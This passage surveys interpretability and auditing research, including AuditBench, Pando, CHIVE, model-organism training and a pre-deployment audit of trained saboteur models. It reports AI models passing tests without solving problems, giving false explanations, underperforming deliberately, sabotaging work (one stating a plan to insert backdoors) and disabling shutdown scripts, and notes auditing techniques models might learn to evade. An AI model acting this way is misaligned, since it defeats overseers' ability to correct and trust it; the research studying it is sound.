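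Relevant evidence doesn't always lead an auditing agent to the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

Sometimes a tool greatly improves on chat alone. For one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, auditing with chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding an SAE raised this to 8. The count was 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

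### Pando and the elicitation confounder

A tool can appear to help only because the agent without it asked the model poor questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Suppose an agent with an SAE identifies a hidden rule 80% of the time and an agent that asks a few ordinary questions manages 50%. If asking the model why it made a decision would also have given 80%, the 30-point gap only shows that the second agent asked poor questions.

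They derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the examples an investigator has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The tool's greatest possible gain in accuracy is

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

where $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, and $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ once the rest is known. If the model states its rule truthfully and completely, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. The bound doesn't rule out gains from weak signals. Even 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, could allow a gain of up to 5 points.

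Pando therefore controls how its models explain their decisions. Its 720 models, all versions of the small model Gemma-2-2B, make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and a third to answer only yes or no.

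An agent saw ten decisions and, in most set-ups, the output of one tool on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this information, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, plus or minus about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
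| Model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations were truthful, reading them worked best. When explanations were absent or false, gradients and RelP improved results by about 3 to 5 points over using the ten decisions alone. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

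The gain from RelP looks smaller against a stronger baseline. Zhong and colleagues tested a program that takes a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without using the model's internals. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, so RelP beat it by 2.6 and 0.2 points. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor wouldn't normally know. Still, its score suggests that some of RelP's gain came from making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect reasoning about the examples.

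#### Why gradients did better

Finding the relevant fields is only part of the task. For the deepest trees, RelP raised a score for naming the right fields from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree of that depth contains 15 tests, and ten examples can't determine all their thresholds.

To find out what each tool was detecting, Zhong and colleagues converted its output into an importance score for each field. For the five non-numerical fields in the car-buying models, they then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was scored, what value it had and whether the hidden rule used it.

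| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave "colour" about the same score whether or not the model used colour to decide. It mostly detected what the input was about, while RelP and gradients detected what affected the decision. The task suits gradients because every possible cause is a labelled piece of text and the output is a single word. A cause that the model has to infer from a whole conversation would be harder to score.

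An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results. The best added only one to two points to RelP's accuracy, and the agent found no new kind of signal.

### CHIVE and naturally occurring behaviour

Researchers planted the behaviours studied in AuditBench and Pando. CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues' automated pipeline for prompt experiments, looks for unexpected behaviour that nobody planted, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it.

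The researchers turned each experiment into a prediction question. In the randomNum case, a predictor sees the conversation with Gemma-3-27B and estimates the probability of the claim that renaming "max" and "min" would change the rate of Gemma's mistake by at least 30 percentage points (the real change was 83). The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigating agent chose to test.

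Predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives their AUROC on 1,294 claims.

| Information given | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

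No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of tool calls did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a fragment of automatically reconstructed code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated the same phrase throughout and did not mention where the code came from. The predictor took this as a sign of a memorised association and correctly expected Gemma to repeat the mistake when the fragment appeared alone.

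In another case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Across all the claims, the NLA's successes and failures roughly cancelled out. With the NLA's descriptions, Opus answered more often that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature to be edited and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a link were common but mostly repeated what Opus could already see in the conversation.

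Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene. The right answer to each question is the result of editing a prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would just run the experiment, and one that could steer or patch activations might come close. Excluding these tools keeps the test fair but leaves out the methods that are best at establishing causes.

#### Training models on the experiments

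Karvonen and colleagues used the same data to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models' predictions improved on new conversations, including ones from a source not used in training, and came within 0.03 AUROC of those made by Opus 4.8 from reading the same conversations.

In one test with planted hints, users added their own opinion to a moral question, and the model had to judge whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't.

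When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B as Qwen did, it predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the reverse was also true, so the models don't appear to rely on introspection. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the specific claims in them were often wrong.

### Why the results differ

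A planted secret often appears in a model's activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. If the secret is the word "gold", an auditor can look for active concepts that the prompt doesn't contain. In CHIVE, the cause of the behaviour is usually already in the prompt, as "max" and "min" were, so a list of active concepts gives the predictor little new information. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as the main reason that tools that had helped in auditing games failed in their test.

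The questions differ too. An investigator in AuditBench has to think of the behaviour, so a single suggestive word can be enough. CHIVE supplies a hypothesis, and judging whether it is true requires causal evidence. Pando is also about what drives a decision, and the methods that helped there estimate how the output would respond to a change in the input. CHIVE didn't test gradients or RelP, so its negative result doesn't contradict Pando's positive one. Running RelP on CHIVE's questions would be an informative next experiment, but it would first require a way to express a behaviour such as "misstates the function's range" as a single number.

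Differences in baselines explain more of the disagreement. In AuditBench, white-box tools beat plain chat on some models but did not beat the best black-box tools. In CHIVE, the baseline was a strong language model given the whole conversation, which left less room for a tool to improve the predictions. Access also matters, because the winners of the 2025 game could search the training data and CHIVE's predictors couldn't.

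Barez and colleagues conclude that how to make white-box tools give agents a large advantage is still an open problem.

### How the test models were trained

AuditBench showed that the same behaviour can be easy or hard to find depending on how a model learned it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this more systematically with 61 small models. The models were trained to treat false facts about baking cakes as true, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, and tested white-box tools on the same task for each model.

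The behaviour was still much easier for the tools to find in some models than in others, and no ranking of the training methods was consistent across behaviours and base models. The most realistic method was to rewrite part of the data used in a model's original preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret.

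Copying a behaviour into another model made it even harder to find. The researchers made each copy by training a different base model on the original model's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the copies. This is probably because the original training data had an unnatural style that left traces in the activations, while the copies learned from more ordinary-looking answers.

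Mixing in unrelated training data, which Minder and colleagues had found to weaken such traces, had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The tools generally did better when given the model's original version for comparison, which auditors of a new model may not have. All these models had about a billion weights and harmless behaviours, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

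Artificial training can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the released Pando models had lost some of their ability to chat and wrote reasoning that was easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of them using preference pairs, which undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may partly reflect the damage to the models, though this evidence is only correlational.

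Wang and colleagues then trained models with biases in medical reasoning and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. One bias led a model to choose lower doses for Asian patients, and another led to more aggressive treatment for young patients. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and SAE features all helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79). This is another case of the elicitation confounder, since a white-box tool adds little when the model's own reasoning reveals the bias.

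### Audits before release

There is less evidence about how well real audits work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

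The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but they were hard to find among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

The audit relied on behaviour alone, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Some stated their intentions outright. After the audit, one completed the words "The next time I'm deployed," with "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." A model that conceals its aims could be much harder to catch this way. In another 2025 auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

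Developers use white-box tools in real audits, mostly for questions that nobody can check independently, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic usually hedges these findings in its published reports. They also re-examined four cases in which an NLA had suggested why Claude behaved oddly, such as when it answered English prompts in Russian. Given only a description of each behaviour, two older Claude models named the reported cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An auditor could therefore have come up with these explanations without the NLA, but would still have needed evidence to choose between them.

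## How researchers think the record should guide new work

In head-to-head tests, complicated white-box tools have often added little to simple ones. Some researchers conclude that the field should choose its problems differently, while others conclude that it needs more time or stricter standards.

### Starting from a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, which means working out everything a network computes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's new approach. The team starts from a long-term goal, such as making future models believe that they aren't being tested. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. Researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the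 chain of thought, probing and steering, and build something more complicated only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that shows whether the findings are true and useful.

Nanda's main evidence is his team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the first half of 2024, the team worked on reconstructing activations more accurately, and he says it learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The team learned much more from practical tasks, including that SAEs were better at suggesting hypotheses than at detecting or steering known concepts.

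In another of the team's cases, changing the prompt was enough to explain the model's behaviour. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a terminal, told it that it would be shut down before finishing, and left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. Gemini sometimes disabled the script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. This explanation doesn't cover every model, because the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

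Critics object that this procedure would screen out discoveries whose value becomes clear only later. One commenter on the team's announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Interpretability has smaller examples. Potts notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. However, such examples leave out the open-ended projects that produced nothing useful. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to the commenter that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. The team agrees that part of the field should do open-ended research, but thinks interpretability researchers already do more of it than its results justify. Neither side has figures to support its view of the right balance.

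*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that improvement on a chosen metric, rather than understanding of a model, will end up deciding which research continues. White-box research has to compete with black-box baselines that don't have its extra overhead. The post's example is natural-language autoencoders, which can describe things that an activation doesn't contain and don't show which part of the activation produced a description.

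The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. A researcher can predict what an intervention will do and then test the prediction, or play an auditing game. This answers the first half of the complaint, provided researchers choose such tasks. The point about resources is weaker, because if a tool does a job equally well with fewer resources, that is a good reason to prefer it for that job.

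A more serious problem is that today's tasks may favour methods that will stop working. Another commenter gave the example of prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, but more capable ones may learn to recognise it. The commenter suggested testing it on models that researchers have made aware of the technique. The best tools in AuditBench also got models to continue text that someone else had started, so their lead over white-box tools may not last.

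### Aiming for a full explanation

Pragmatic work may also be too modest. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that full understanding could provide guarantees, such as a guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. It asks whether pragmatic work does more than strengthen existing plans.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) gives two reasons to keep trying to understand models fully. The first is an analogy with software, where printing a few values at a time can help find a fault, but a debugger that shows the program's internal state often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. The second is that future AI will probably be very different from current models, so a safety method may fail without warning unless researchers know why it works and can tell which changes would break it.

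As evidence of progress, Gao compares two generations of circuits. The circuit for indirect object identification, first released in 2022, has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In OpenAI's models whose weights are mostly zero, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. These circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, not just over prompts for the task. But OpenAI trained these models to be easy to interpret, and Gao says randomly chosen neurons in them are generally much harder to understand than the ones in the circuits. He next hopes to see an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

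Gao also argues that researchers can measure the progress of ambitious work. For instance, they can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. On the strictest tests he and others can devise, every existing technique scores zero, so they use weaker tests. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, and it also shows how far away the goal is.

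One commenter replied that the goal is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Restricting the aim to one question at a time doesn't solve this, because to be certain that a model isn't deceiving its users, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when the main ones stop working, show how easy such a mechanism is to miss. If researchers settle for strong but inconclusive evidence, the commenter sees little difference between their work and pragmatic work.

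Nanda had made a related argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He expects errors in the tools to prevent very confident conclusions, and values interpretability as one safeguard among several. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks better interpretability could limit the range of possible errors. The closest work so far is by Gross and colleagues, who turn explanations into proofs, but their guarantees cover only tiny networks and weaken quickly as the proofs get shorter.

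Another commenter's argument for ambitious work depends least on certainty. Pragmatic methods usually find a signal of bad behaviour and act on it, but training against that signal can teach the model to hide it. Developers who understand the cause of the behaviour can correct the cause instead, which would be valuable even if their explanation covered only part of the network.

### Exploring freely or using benchmarks

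Both camps want some way to measure progress. In their 2024 note *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn warn against relying on scores too early. Researchers in a mature science know which hypotheses to compare and what their measurements mean. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is a useful concept, so a precise score may measure the wrong thing. In an example from Olah and Jermyn's own team at Anthropic, a new penalty for training dictionaries of features looked promising on summary statistics, but the researchers examined the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

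Some researchers suggest looking for structure too complex to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need a significance test to recognize that the cells he saw through a microscope were real. Their example from neural networks is the intricate pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. They add that the structure must not come from another source. By their account, many saliency maps fail this test because the maps mostly reproduce the structure of the image.

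This approach works well for showing that something is there, but not for showing what it is. *Zoom In* used it and found real structure in a circuit of car and dog neurons, but Cammarata now rejects the paper's explanation, superposition. For six years, nobody ran the tests that might have overturned that explanation.

Christopher Potts, who helped create AxBench, thinks that a field without benchmarks follows fashion. His main example is SAEs. By his account, people treated them as if they were the whole of interpretability from about May 2024 to March 2025, with no record of success to justify this. Negative results from outsiders had little effect, but when influential supporters began to voice doubts, opinion turned against SAEs as abruptly as it had turned toward them. Potts also points to the expense, estimating that the computing power needed to train one public collection of SAEs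 would cost more than $200,000.

He argues that benchmarks give unfashionable people a hearing, because a good score is hard to ignore. He began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a program more than 30 years after it appeared. He accepts that benchmarks can encourage small improvements to old ideas. But his group built AxBench in a few months on very little money, so he thinks researchers could make new benchmarks whenever their ideas change.

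Potts has a stake in this, since his group works on methods that compete with SAEs. The record also shows that benchmarks can mislead. In MIB, the method with the best score on one measure did badly on another that checks how closely a circuit matches the model. AxBench's first results understated what SAEs could do, largely because the latents had poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen could show this because the test was public and they could rerun it. Nobody could rerun the reading of the car circuit in the same way, which is a reason to pair any striking observation with a prediction that others can check.

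### Standards for claims

Researchers could also leave the choice of topic open and set standards for what they claim. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three. A claim should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, holding across repeated analyses and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do under new conditions.

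Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose that one neuron causes this choice, and that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit all the training data but predict different results for women who are doctors and men who aren't, so researchers can tell them apart only by testing new sentences.

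Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have named and then base their answer on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
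| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements, and some are hard to defend. Jain and Wallace found evidence against the claim that attention weights explain predictions, so at least that claim was falsifiable. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, although Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests missed most of them in unfamiliar datasets. The table has no row for activation patching, even though Lee and colleagues say causal methods come closer to being falsifiable. The three standards work better for single claims than for whole families of methods, because the same probe can support a modest claim but not a bold one.

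The kind of test should also depend on the claim. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended that researchers who claim their method helps with an application should test it in that application, or with people doing a closely related task. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates mathematical properties, which researchers can check without users, from claims that people can predict a model's behaviour, which need a user study. Few of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed included a user study.

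Barez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole research programmes in a framework for choosing between six of them. Besides pragmatic and ambitious work, they list research on how models learn, what caused a behaviour, models that interpret themselves, and automation. The framework resolves part of the dispute, because a team auditing a model before release and a team studying how hidden goals form in training have little reason to use the same methods. But matching methods to purposes doesn't settle how much of the field's money and staff each purpose should get, which is the main disagreement between Nanda and his critics.

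### Research by AI agents

Automation could strengthen the case for ambitious work by making it much cheaper. Cammarata proposes studying a network's neurons and circuits directly and having AI agents run very large numbers of experiments to test explanations. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* predicts that developers will soon be able to make models more interpretable at a predictable rate simply by using more compute. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it would benefit if this were true.

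The automated search in Pando is a small test of that prediction. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about $600 of model use to try to improve an auditing agent. Claude Code could develop its ideas only on models that decide whether to buy a car and give no explanations. On those models, accuracy was 76.8% with gradients, 80.7% with relevance patching and 82.7% with Claude Code's best version. On other kinds of decision, accuracy was 79.2% with relevance patching and 80.6% with that version. The improvements came from combining relevance patching with candidate rules, checking steps and more compact prompts. Claude Code discarded more than 45 attempts, including some that used SAE features, attention weights and hidden states.

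This doesn't refute Cammarata, because the two tasks differ. Pando's agent had to find a better tool, and trying more combinations of existing signals may never produce a new signal. Agents can split the work of describing neurons into many small parts, each with its own test. A single run is also weak evidence of what later agents could do.

There is some evidence that the direct approach produces useful tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. So neurons are a reasonable option when there are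 no labels, but these results don't show that a large number of descriptions is enough to understand the whole network.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) responds to both Nanda and Gao with a third approach. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, rather than have agents use existing tools. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts that people can read, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. More data and compute should improve the assistant.

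The difficulty is getting the assistant's knowledge into a form that people can trust. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of prompt experiments, the models became good at predicting the effects of changes, but their written explanations misled strong readers. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that a model's explanations of itself are unreliable and calls for checks on the underlying mechanism. An agent that tests thousands of explanations will also find some that pass by chance. Automation therefore makes it more important to retest explanations on fresh data and with interventions that the agent didn't choose.
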